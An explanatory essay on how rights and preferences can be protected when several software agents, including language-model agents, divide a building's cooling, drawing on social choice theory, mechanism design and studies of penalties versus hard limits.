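# Protecting people's rights and preferences when several automated agents manage a shared resource

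## The people, the agents and the resource they share

A shared resource is one that several parties use, and one party's use can leave less for the others. Examples include cooling in a building, power on a local grid, places in a school class and space on a pavement. Traditionally, managers, prices, queues and customs have determined who gets how much. Software agents now do some of this allocation. An agent is software that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out with some independence. Several agents, built by different companies and working for different people, may manage the same resource at once.

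Engineers usually try to make each agent safe and accurate individually. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues that this approach overlooks harm that no single agent chose but that can arise when individually safe agents interact. He proposes treating a building as a society of negotiating parties and asking what rules should bind them all. The design must then also consider the people who live with the outcome. They need some assurance that their preferences count and their rights hold, and some way of knowing who decides when their wishes differ from the system's goal.

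### One building on a hot afternoon

A mixed-use environment is a place that people use at the same time for different purposes, such as a building that contains flats, an office and a shop. On a hot afternoon, for example, the building's chillers might be able to deliver 100 kilowatts (kW) of cooling when the flats, office and shop could together use 160 kW.

| Party | Most it can use | Value of each kilowatt | Least it needs for safety |
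|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 60 kW | 5 | none |
| Office | 60 kW | 3 | none |
| Flats | 40 kW | 2 | 20 kW |

With less than 20 kW, the flats reach a temperature dangerous to their residents. The values are points on a common scale, which the example assumes exists. If the points come from what each party would pay, a low figure for the residents may reflect only that households have less money than shops, not that they care little.

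Each of the three parties has an agent that requests cooling for it. The operator, the company that runs the building's plant, has an agent that controls the chillers and keeps the energy bill low. The electricity network has a fifth agent, which offers payment when the building reduces its demand. In a similar hypothetical example from Ghoroghi, the network's agent asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kW between 2 and 4 p.m., and the operator's agent proposes to earn the payment by letting the rooms warm up.

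A preference is what someone would rather have, and others may trade it against what they want. The office staff would rather work at 22 degrees than at 25, but they might accept 25 in return for a lower service charge. A right is a legal or moral claim that others must respect even when overriding it would raise the total benefit. If the residents have a right to be safe from dangerous heat, the shop cannot take their first 20 kW just because it values each kilowatt at 5 points and they value it at 2. This matters here because the division with the highest total value leaves the flats with no cooling. Someone still has to decide what temperature counts as dangerous. Ghoroghi's building has a ceiling of 28 degrees in occupied rooms, and he calls that figure a political choice.

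A stakeholder is any person or group whose interests the use of the resource affects, whether or not an agent acts for them. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company that owns the shop is the principal of the shop's agent. The cashiers are stakeholders, and they may feel the heat differently from their employer. An elderly father visiting one of the flats for a week has no agent, and neither does a subtenant who rents a room from the official tenant. Ghoroghi's ceiling is meant to protect such people, who are "not at the bargaining table" and may tolerate heat less well than the average occupant. The flats' residents do have an agent, but the landlord may have chosen and configured it, and Ghoroghi expects many tenants to depend on a representative they did not appoint.

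An objective is the quantity that an optimising system is designed to maximise or minimise. Its exact form matters. In *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, Ygge and Akkermans simulated 100 offices that drew cold air from one pipe, and scored each method of control by how evenly it served them. The score is the standard deviation, across all the offices, of the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature the occupant requested, and lower is better. Because the standard deviation measures only how far the gaps differ from their average, a building in which every office is five degrees too warm gets a perfect score of zero. Ygge and Akkermans took the measure from earlier work so that they could compare results, and they conceded that its merits were debatable.

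Owners of commercial buildings often care about a different quantity. Russo (2026), in *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*, reports that the company Noda promotes its agents as increasing net operating income, a building's income minus its running costs. A resident's discomfort with the temperature doesn't reduce that figure unless it eventually costs the owner rent.

### Three conflicts that look alike

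When a resident complains that her flat is too hot, the cause may be a conflict between people's preferences, between agents with different objectives, or between her and the system.

People disagree about temperature with or without software. Zeiler, Boxem and colleagues report in *Individual User Behavior Leading Factor in Comfort Control* that differences in clothing alone can make the comfortable temperature in one office range from 21 to 26 degrees. They object that averaging undermines what individuals want, yet in the system they tested, each room's agent adjusted the temperature by the average vote of the occupants' agents. Qiao, Liu and Guy, in *Multi-Agent Building Control in Shared Environment*, chose a different sharing rule, or procedure for turning stated preferences into an allocation. Their design gives each occupant a privilege, for instance a number from 0 to 9, which the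 zone's agent uses to reconcile preferences. Occupants may therefore disagree about the privileges instead, since whoever assigns them decides whose preferences count more.

Agents can conflict even when the people involved have no dispute. Lesser, Atighetchi and colleagues give a domestic example in *The UMASS Intelligent Home Project*. If the dishwasher and the washing machine run while someone is taking a shower, the shower probably goes cold and the dishes may come out dirty, which nobody in the house wanted. In their simulated home, each appliance has an agent, and the agents negotiate over hot water, electricity, noise and room temperature, so the dishwasher's agent may choose a cold cycle or wait. Agreement between agents doesn't guarantee a good result for people, though. In the building with the shop, the operator's agent and the network's agent could quickly agree on a payment for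 reduced demand. The deal would suit both companies but make the flats hotter.

The remaining conflict is between a person and the system, as when a resident turns her thermostat down and the software turns it up again. An override is a person's action that cancels or changes what an automated system has set. In the design by Qiao and colleagues, occupants can override the agents by operating the equipment directly. The design also has fixed rules for safety, security and economy. When an occupant's preference conflicts with one of these rules, the rule's priority determines which prevails, so cost can take precedence over comfort before anyone touches a switch. An override also affects other people. On an afternoon with only 100 kW to divide, the cooling that one resident takes back has to come from somebody else.

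### Who sets the goal, who changes the rules, who decides now

Authority over such a building also has three parts. Someone sets the objective, such as the lowest energy bill. Someone can change the rules, such as the permitted temperature range or whose votes count. And someone makes decisions in the moment, at a thermostat or in a control room, or leaves them to an agent.

A Dutch trial shows how designers distribute these powers, often before the people concerned have arrived. *Smart field test* (Jelsma, Kets and colleagues, 2002) describes a prototype at the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands in which software agents represented about 25 office workers on one open-plan floor. The design team wrote the software so that the building's managers controlled the corridors and halls and everything to do with cost and energy trading. The workers could influence the temperature where they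 sat, within limits that the managers set, and could choose whether to use an energy-saving option. For much of the design process, the team did not know which department would move in.

Ghoroghi makes the power to change rules more explicit. In his building, the tenants' agent has delegated authority, meaning that it may make certain decisions without asking its principal. It may raise the upper limit of the summer comfort range from 26 to 27 degrees if the tenants receive compensation, and it must log each use of that power. It may not change the 28-degree ceiling. That change requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval.

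One person can hold one kind of authority and lack the others. If the resident's override works, her flat cools down, but the operator's agent will minimise the bill again tomorrow under the same rules, and she will again have to notice the heat and intervene. Her authority in the moment gives no protection if she is asleep or away, or if the person in the flat is her visiting father, who does not know about the thermostat.

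Designers have four broad ways of protecting the people in the building. They can include people's preferences in the objective, so that discomfort in the flats lowers the score the system is designed to raise. They can set limits that the optimiser may not cross, such as a 20 kW reserve for the flats, however much the shop would gain from using it. They can give each person an agent that bargains for cooling on that person's behalf. Or they can let a human, such as a resident, a manager or an outside adjudicator, cancel what the agents have arranged.

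### From bidding controllers to language models

Researchers began putting agents into building control in the 1990s. In one early design, agents for separate offices traded cold air in an auction, which ran regularly as part of a real building's energy management system. Ygge and Akkermans rebuilt that auction in simulation at the end of the decade and confirmed that it outperformed separate controllers for each office. They attributed this to information about the whole building that the agents had before bidding began. A conventional controller with the same information did much better than the auction. A market of their own design then matched that controller while using only local data. It made the offices no more comfortable, so their case for agents rested on not having to gather all the data in one place.

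In the 2000s, designers who wanted agents to act for individual office workers had to decide what it means to represent someone. The team behind the Dutch trial chose hourly votes for warmer or colder, with the running tally visible to everyone in the zone. It had considered letting each group of workers agree on a temperature, but feared quarrels. It also decided against averaging individual requests in the background, because it feared that people would not trust a result they could not follow. The workers did not use the system much and reported no gain in comfort.

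In *Control and Learning of Ambience by an Intelligent Building* (2005), Rutishauser, Joller and Douglas described agents that controlled parts of a commercial building and learned from what occupants did, so nobody had to vote. Two years later, Qiao and colleagues pointed out a drawback: a system that monitors a room without knowing who pressed the switch cannot attribute the preferences it learns to a person. The subtenant's habits would merge with the tenant's. By 2008, Zeiler and colleagues were reporting on Dutch offices with agents at three levels. Agents for the users pursued personal comfort and negotiated with agents for the rooms, while an agent for the whole building optimised energy.

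Language models have changed both how people talk to agents and how agents negotiate with each other. He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings*, built a prototype that takes requests in ordinary language, analyses a household's energy data and operates its appliances. On 120 test queries, it was accurate in 86% of device-control tasks but only 49% of cost estimates, so it would be a weak guide for a resident who wants to know what an extra hour of cooling will cost. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes older agents as negotiating under fixed protocols with an explicit utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome. Agents built on language models argue, reframe, concede and appeal to fairness, which suits disputes that are hard to express mathematically but makes the outcome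 less predictable. It also makes a resident's agent harder to inspect than an older one, whose formula an adviser could read to see how much weight it gave to heat.

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for occupants. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), simulated family members with different personalities each suggest a temperature, and a family representative submits a figure to a poll of the whole apartment building. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cautions that such artificial occupants rest on untested assumptions about how well generated text captures real people's thermal preferences.

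Companies are deploying automated building systems ahead of the published evidence. Noda claims a portfolio of 1,200 buildings and says that its platform finds and fixes problems without human intervention. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell has introduced agents that coordinate actions across a building's existing systems, and that a pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed work up to March 2026 and found four studies that had reached the pilot stage and none that reported sustained operation. Two of the four describe the same trial, in which a language model set temperatures in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, with people still involved in the control. The reported energy savings were 47.9%.

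### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give the firmest but narrowest conclusions. A proof can establish, for every building that fits its assumptions, that a sharing rule never leaves the flats below 20 kW or that no rule can have some desirable combination of properties, but it cannot establish that the shop's 5 and the residents' 2 measure anything real. Designs show whether an engineer can write a protection down precisely enough for a machine to apply it. Ghoroghi writes one down this precisely for a single event, and describes his assumed error in predicting room temperatures as illustrative.

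Experiments with agents show how particular software behaves under particular conditions, and they can expose failures that nobody would want to cause in an occupied building. Their weakness is that they are far removed from real operation. Of the 15 papers on control in the review by Neubauer and colleagues, 12 used only simulation, and such simulations leave out equipment faults, network delays and operators who step in. Language models add another difficulty because the same system can give different answers on repeated runs, so a single good result may overstate how well it performs.

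Field studies reveal problems that designers did not think to simulate. During the Dutch trial, the researchers found that the building was so well insulated that it needed active heating only briefly in the early morning, before staff arrived, so the votes could change very little for most of the day. The trial covered one floor for six weeks and had no control group, so it is better evidence of how such a system can fail than of how often it does.

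Case reports from courts, regulators and the press can prove that an automated decision harmed someone and sometimes explain how. They are poor evidence of how often such harm occurs, because decisions that cause no harm go unreported. Companies' accounts of their own successes have the opposite bias, and Noda's performance figures come from the company itself. Statutes and judgments establish what a person may demand and from whom, but a tenant with a good claim against her landlord over the heat in her flat may still lack the temperature records, money or time to pursue it.

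## Formal results on combining preferences

The most direct way to protect the people in a building is to count their preferences when dividing the cooling. A sharing rule counts them in a fixed way, so economists and mathematicians can prove what it guarantees before anyone installs it. Some of the proofs are encouraging, but others show that no rule can have every property people would want, so the designer has to choose which ones to give up.

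### Three ways to divide 100 kilowatts

Suppose for now that the agents in the cooling example report their true figures. The shop values up to 60 kW at 5 points per kW, the office up to 60 kW at 3, and the flats up to 40 kW at 2. Each party's share of the 100 kW then depends heavily on the allocation rule.

| Sharing rule | Shop | Office | Flats | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value | 60 kW | 40 kW | 0 kW | 420 |
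| Equal share of each party's demand | 37.5 kW | 37.5 kW | 25 kW | 350 |
| Highest product of the parties' values | 33.3 kW | 33.3 kW | 33.3 kW | 333 |

To reach the highest total, the operator gives the party with the highest value per kilowatt all it can use, then moves to the next. The shop gets 60 kW, worth 300 points, and the office gets 40 kW, worth 120. Moving a kilowatt from the office to the flats would lower the total by one point, so the flats get nothing.

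Giving every party the same share of its demand doesn't require knowing how much each one values cooling. The chillers can meet 62.5% of the total demand, so every party gets 62.5% of what it can use.

The product rule multiplies the three parties' values and selects the division with the largest result. A party with no cooling would make the product zero, so the rule never leaves anyone with nothing. It also helps when the points may not be comparable. If the shop's points were worth half as much as everyone else's, the product would halve for every division, and the same division would still win. Under the total-value rule, halving the shop's 5 points to 2.5 would move it behind the office in the queue.

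Equal shares of demand and the product rule both keep the flats above the 20 kW they need for safety, but only because of that afternoon's figures. None of the three rules takes this 20 kW minimum into account. Equal shares of demand would leave the flats below it if the chillers delivered less than 80 kW, and the product rule would do so if they delivered less than 60 kW.

The product rule also depends on who counts as a party. If the shop registered two agents, each asking for 30 kW, each of the four parties would get 25 kW, giving the shop 50 kW in total. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call a rule false-name-proof when nobody can benefit from taking part under several accounts. An operator can check how many shops the building has, but someone must still decide whether to count a block of flats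 as one party or as thirty households.

### What an agent can gain by misreporting

Agents may have good reason to lie. If the flats' agent reports a value of 6 instead of 2, the total-value rule gives the shop 60 kW, the flats 40 kW and the office nothing. The reported total is 540 points, but the true total is 380, which is 40 less than with honest reports. The lie keeps the residents safe, but the office's agent could respond by reporting 7. The office would then get 60 kW, the flats 40 kW and the shop nothing, and the true total would fall to 260.

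Under other rules, agents can gain from different lies. If each party gets the same fraction of its stated demand, the shop's agent could falsely claim that the shop can use 120 kW. The shop would then get 54.5 kW, the office 27.3 and the flats 18.2, which would put the residents in danger. In this example, exaggerating the value per kilowatt doesn't change the product rule's result, because that result doesn't depend on the scale of each party's points. But when each extra kilowatt is worth less to a party than the one before, its agent can manipulate the result by lying about how quickly the value falls.

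Ghoroghi recommends that designers of building agents learn from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested parties with private information. One of its classical tools, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, discourages parties from exaggerating their values by charging each one the loss its presence causes the others.

In the cooling example, the calculation starts from the honest division of 60, 40 and 0:

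- **Shop.** Without it, the office would get 60 kW and the flats 40, worth 180 + 80 = 260. With the shop there, they get 120 between them. The shop pays 140.
- **Office.** Without it, the shop would get 60 kW and the flats 40, worth 300 + 80 = 380. With the office there, they get 300 between them. The office pays 80.
- **Flats.** The shop and office get 420 whether or not the flats take part, so the flats pay nothing.

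Honesty is now the best policy for each party, whatever the others report. A party's net benefit is the true value of its share minus its payment. The payment is the most the others could have had without it, minus what they get with it. So the net benefit can also be written as

*own true value + the others' reported value − the most the others could have had without it*.

The party can't affect the last term, so it does best when the operator picks the division with the largest sum of the first two. An honest report leads the operator to pick that division. If the flats' agent reports 6, for example, the residents get 40 kW, worth 80 points to them. The other parties' total falls from 420 to 300, so the flats must pay 120 and end up 40 points worse off than if their agent had told the truth.

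Truthful reporting still leaves the flats with no cooling. The payments encourage an honest report of 2 but don't address the reasons the figure is 2, which may include the residents' lack of money.

The payments total 220 points. If the operator keeps them, it earns more when cooling is scarce. If the residents receive them, which seems fairer, their agent could again profit by exaggerating. For example, a report of 2.9 would leave the division unchanged but raise the payments to 292. The proof also assumes that each party acts alone. If one landlord owned the office and configured the flats' agent, he could have it report a value of zero. The residents would still get no cooling, but the office's bill would fall from 80 to zero.

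### What no rule can do

All of these calculations except equal shares of demand use points, and comparing points between people is controversial. In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a group can do with rankings alone. He looked for a procedure that would turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent group ranking, and set conditions that most people would accept:

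- It must work whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes an exception for the simplest cases. With two options, for instance, a majority vote works.

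An example from Conitzer and colleagues makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that 23 residents rank three cooling schedules, A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A majority prefers A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so majority preference goes round in a circle. Three respected voting methods then produce three different winners:

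- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's win over B, and B comes first.

The Borda result also depends on A, even though A has no chance of winning. C was ahead of B while A was on the list, but if A drops out, B beats C by 13 to 10. Whoever writes the list of schedules therefore has some power over the result.

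The usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop independence of irrelevant alternatives, as all three voting methods do. Another is to drop the requirement that the procedure work for any set of rankings. If every resident has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, majority preferences don't form a cycle, and the median ideal temperature wins. A designer can also use points instead of rankings, as in the cooling example, but must then justify comparing one person's points with another's.

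In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about honest voting. It covers rules that choose a single winner without using chance or payments, when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under every such rule except a dictatorship, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may find this harder if they don't know how others will vote, but a designer usually can't guarantee that they won't know. This protection would be even less dependable if an agent could test thousands of possible reports against a copy of the rule.

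Limiting the range of preferences helps here too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating something from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two a 6, so their honest ratings average 5. By reporting 0, the first person pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6 whatever the first person reports. A thermostat that uses the median request would therefore give occupants no reason to exaggerate, provided that each only wants the temperature to be as close as possible to one ideal. However, the median ignores how strongly people feel, so a visitor whom the heat could make ill has the same influence as a worker who would rather not take off a jumper.

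The theorem doesn't apply to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments because it assumes that no payments are made, but these payments require that everyone can express their preferences in money. The theorem also assumes that chance plays no part, so it doesn't cover drawing lots to decide whose wishes prevail. With lots, no one gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if their name is drawn, but the residents' safety then depends on whose name that is.

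In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that payments also have limits. They considered one seller and one buyer who each know privately what an item is worth to them. Neither person's value reveals anything about the other's, and nobody knows in advance which is higher. When both people act in their own interest, no trading rule can meet all three of these conditions: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, no outside money is needed, and neither person expects to lose by taking part.

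Suppose the office already owns a kilowatt that it values at 3 and the shop values at 5. At any agreed price between 3 and 5, the shop's agent has a reason to understate its value and the office's agent has a reason to overstate its own. To make both agents report honestly, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method would charge the shop 3, the office's loss, and pay the office 5, the shop's gain, so someone else must pay the remaining 2. The same method produced a surplus of 220 in the earlier example because nobody owned the cooling initially. The shortfall appears once a lease or contract gives somebody a claim that others want to buy.

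A building could avoid the problem by fixing the price at 4 and letting either side refuse, but that gives up some worthwhile trades, such as one between a buyer who values the kilowatt at 5 and a seller who values it at 4.5. It could also use outside money, a role Ghoroghi proposes for public subsidy when landlords and tenants negotiate over energy improvements. A lease could oblige the parties to take part even when they expect to lose, or a meter could reveal a value that one side would prefer to hide. Each of these options drops one assumption or aim of the theorem. Ghoroghi sees the question as which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it.

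### Can people have rights and also get what they all want?

Arrow's conditions include no individual rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) added a very small one, under which at least two people each have some personal matter on which their own preference determines the group's. He kept Arrow's conditions that any preferences are possible and that unanimous preferences prevail, and proved that these three requirements can conflict.

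Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Mr A, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the impressionable Mr B to it. Mr B would most like Mr A to have to read it, and would next choose to read it himself. His last choice is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

If the choice is between Mr A reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal would let Mr A decide. He prefers that nobody read it, so that outcome is better. If the choice is between Mr B reading it and nobody reading it, Mr B should decide, and he prefers to read it, so Mr B reading it is better. But both men prefer Mr A reading it to Mr B reading it. Every option is therefore worse than some other option, and there is no best one. The proof doesn't need independence of irrelevant alternatives, so dropping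 that condition, the usual way around Arrow's theorem, doesn't avoid this result.

The conflict arises because each man has preferences about what the other does. Neighbours often have such preferences. A resident may object to the man upstairs cooling his flat all night, even if it makes no difference to hers. An agent that counts every preference may let her objection override his right to control his own thermostat. A designer could drop the requirement to accept whatever preferences people have, and exclude those about other people's private affairs. Someone would then have to decide what is private, which is difficult when cooling one flat leaves less for another.

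Gibbard suggested in 1974 that a person's right should lapse when using it would leave that person worse off. Mr A has a right not to read the book. If he uses that right, Mr B will use his own right to read the book, the result Mr A likes least. Under Gibbard's proposal, Mr A therefore waives his right and reads the book, which both men prefer to Mr B reading it. This solution keeps unanimity by dropping the assumption that rights always hold.

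Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, adapted one of Gibbard's examples to prove that waivable rights can invite threats. Edwin would most like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry her, and she has a right to marry the judge. If both are honest, they both stay single. But if Angelina falsely claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, using Edwin's right seems likely to lead to the outcome he likes least, her marrying the judge. The rule therefore waives his right, and he marries Angelina.

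Edwin could respond by lying too and claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. The rule would then no longer waive his right, and Angelina would end up with the judge unless she withdrew her claim. Karni observes that the outcome then depends on personality, information and how the two negotiate. The same could happen in a building whose tenants' agent may accept a warmer room in return for compensation. The operator's agent could warn that the electricity network will otherwise cut the supply, and the tenants' agent might be unable to check this.

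In Sen's proof, a right lets a person decide how the group ranks two options. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this misunderstands rights, which instead limit the options from which the group may choose. For example, if someone has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the group should not rank the options in which that person lives in New York. On this view, everyone exercises their rights first, and the group then chooses the best remaining option.

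For the building, Nozick's account means removing every division that gives the flats less than 20 kW before comparing totals, so the shop can't override the residents' safety by reporting a value, however high. But the account no longer guarantees that unanimous preferences prevail. In Sen's example, Mr A refuses to read the book and Mr B reads it, although both would have preferred that Mr A read it and Mr B did not.

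Nozick's account also requires that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time. A 20 kW right for the flats fits within the building's 100 kW of cooling. If the shop also had a contractual right to 60 kW and the office to 40 kW, the rights would total 120 kW and the building couldn't supply them all. Nozick mainly defended people's rights to do as they wish with what they own, which might favour the owner of the chillers over the residents. A designer can accept his account of how rights work and still disagree with him about which rights people have.

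Suzumura traces a series of game-theoretic accounts of rights to Nozick. One of them is by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura himself. Other conceptions of freedom still run into Sen's problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which a tenant isn't free merely because a kind landlord leaves her thermostat alone, since he could change his mind. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this kind of freedom has almost the same formal structure as Sen's minimal rights and is vulnerable to a version of Sen's paradox.

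### The case for using these results in AI

Arrow and Sen founded much of social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their preferences and judgements. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it because they already combine people's preferences, often without saying how.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then uses those predictions to train the first. The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true scale of quality, plus some noise. When people actually disagree, the training merges their views in a way that is hard to inspect. Some standard versions amount to a Borda count. A tenant's agent built on a language model may therefore already reflect a compromise between the preferences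 of strangers.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making this step explicit. Developers could ask a jury to rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings by a published rule before training. They could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and simulate a vote among a representative sample whenever someone uses the system. In a building, Neubauer and colleagues' objection to artificial occupants would also apply to the simulated vote.

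The paper describes three expected benefits of a principled approach. The system should be fairer because more people have a say, and more accurate on questions of fact because a varied group misses less. More people should also be willing to accept it. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that these benefits occur. Its most practical contribution may be to help designers avoid known mistakes.

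One such mistake concerns near-identical options. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant and 48% the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. An operator's agent that drew up a menu of cooling plans could defeat a popular plan in the same way, by offering it in two slightly different versions. Some voting rules are immune to this, but the Borda count is not one of them.

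Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving people who disagree separate AI systems, much as a group might split up and eat at two restaurants. They warn that these systems may come into conflict when they interact, and suggest that it might be best to avoid having several systems with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. Separation is also limited in a building with one cooling plant, because occupants can set different temperatures only while there is enough cooling for everyone.

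Researchers have since taken up much of this programme. The 2026 survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* covers proofs that some training methods violate desirable conditions for combining preferences. It also cautions that classical social choice theory leaves out distinctive features of learning from human feedback.

### Weighting consent by what people have at stake

Most voting rules treat people equally, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. That can seem unfair when a decision is trivial for one person and dangerous for another. In the working paper *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) proposes that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, and that each party's standing should reflect its stake in the outcome.

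The formal version adds up the stakes of everyone who consents and divides by the total stakes of everyone affected. A decision is authorised if the result reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 100%, every affected party must agree. Farzulla allows lower thresholds but insists that they are relaxations of his principle.

Suppose the operator proposes to give the flats no cooling, and the shop and office consent. If a party's stake is the value of all the cooling it could use, the shop has 300 points, the office 180 and the flats 80. The consenting parties then hold 480 of the 560 points, or 86%, and the proposal passes a two-thirds threshold. If the designer also counts the danger to the residents' health and raises the flats' stake to 300, consent falls to 480 of 780 points, or 62%, and the proposal fails. These numbers are invented, but the result of a real vote can also depend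 on how the designer measures stakes.

Farzulla acknowledges that stakes may be uncertain, impossible to compare, or open to strategic exaggeration, and that money may fail to capture dignity, rights or irreversible harm. He recommends recalculating the result under every plausible set of stakes and reporting it as unresolved if the answer changes. Raising the threshold to 100% removes the sensitivity to weights, because anyone with any stake then has a veto. But it may also make some decisions impossible, even when one has to be made, such as how to divide cooling on a hot afternoon.

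His rules for counting consent would be demanding in a real building. People have a stake if the decision exposes them to a consequence, whether or not they complain, so the visiting father counts. Silence doesn't count as consent. Residents who authorise an agent to choose from a list of plans for a year haven't also authorised whoever wrote the list, or any renewal. A veto gives someone little influence if an automated deadline passes before they can use it.

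Farzulla also proposed a formula for predicting friction between parties. It multiplies the stake by (1 + *e*) / (1 + *a*), where *e* is how little the controller knows about a party's preferences and *a* is how closely their objectives agree. He reports that in related simulations with learning agents, the formula predicted losses less well than a model that treated the factors separately. The simulations contained no acts of consent, so they neither support nor undermine the principle. A lack of friction in a building would not prove that people had consented either, since they may have nowhere else to live or find it too hard to object.

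Consent could not replace rights even if the weights were perfect. Farzulla writes that if a right isn't open to trade-offs, the designer should exclude the options that violate it before adding anything up. Otherwise, enough small benefits to other people could outweigh the harm that the right exists to prevent.

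## Designs that place rights outside the objective

A sharing rule that only adds up preferences can leave the flats without cooling, because it treats the residents' first 20 kW like any other power. A designer can protect those 20 kW with a penalty or a hard limit. A penalty lowers an allocation's score in the objective if the residents get less than 20 kW, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. A hard limit rules out any such allocation, whatever its score, and is the only one of the two that matches Nozick's view of rights.

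### Pricing a breach or forbidding it

Suppose the operator's agent still maximizes total value, but loses 2 points for each kilowatt the flats fall short of 20. Each of the flats' first 20 kW is then worth 4 points, 2 for its value to the residents and 2 for the avoided penalty. A kilowatt for the office is worth only 3, so the agent gives the flats their 20 kW.

On a busier day, the office hosts a conference and values each kilowatt at 6. The office and the shop now both outbid the flats, and together they can use all 100 kW.

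| Day | Protection for the flats | Shop | Office | Flats | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 60 kW | 40 kW | 0 kW | 420 |
| Ordinary | Penalty of 2 | 60 kW | 20 kW | 20 kW | 400 |
| Ordinary | Hard limit | 60 kW | 20 kW | 20 kW | 400 |
| Busy | None | 40 kW | 60 kW | 0 kW | 560 |
| Busy | Penalty of 2 | 40 kW | 60 kW | 0 kW | 560 |
| Busy | Hard limit | 20 kW | 60 kW | 20 kW | 500 |

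On the busy day, the operator's agent scores 520 even after the 40-point penalty, compared with 500 for the division that keeps the residents safe. The hard limit holds on both days. It reduces total value by 20 points on the ordinary day and 60 on the busy day, so the reduction is largest when the agent would gain most from breaking the limit.

A larger penalty would also have worked, since it only has to exceed 1 point per kilowatt on the ordinary day and 3 on the busy one. Above such a threshold, a penalty gives the same result as a hard limit, provided that some allocation meets the limit. But the threshold depends on what the other parties report. On the ordinary day, the office's agent could override the 2-point penalty by claiming a value of 4.5 instead of 3, but no claim would let it override the hard limit.

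*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared penalizing discomfort with treating comfort as a hard limit in a simulated house with a heat pump and no cooling. The software had to save electricity while keeping the temperature within a comfort range. With the smallest of twelve penalties, the best plan was not to heat the house at all. With the largest, a controller that planned ahead using a model of the house missed the range by an average of 6.5 kelvin-hours per two-week test (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour). A version meant to act as a hard limit reduced this to 4.3 but used about 7% more energy. Among controllers that learned by trial and error, the hard-limit versions used about 30% more energy.

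None of the hard-limit versions reached zero. Some tests began with the house already outside the range, and the software had no way to cool it, so Liebeskind and colleagues had to approximate the limit with a very large penalty. A limit on commands does not guarantee the temperature of a room. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a rule, used in an occupied house, that blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C, whichever controller proposed it. The rule restricted only the setting, so it could not have kept the house at 17°C if the heating had failed.

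Penalties can also hide a decision. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise deep learning developers for turning firm requirements into fixed-weight penalties. In one of their examples, no weight gives the right answer. The system must minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. If the system instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, any weight *c* below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which goes much further than the limit requires.

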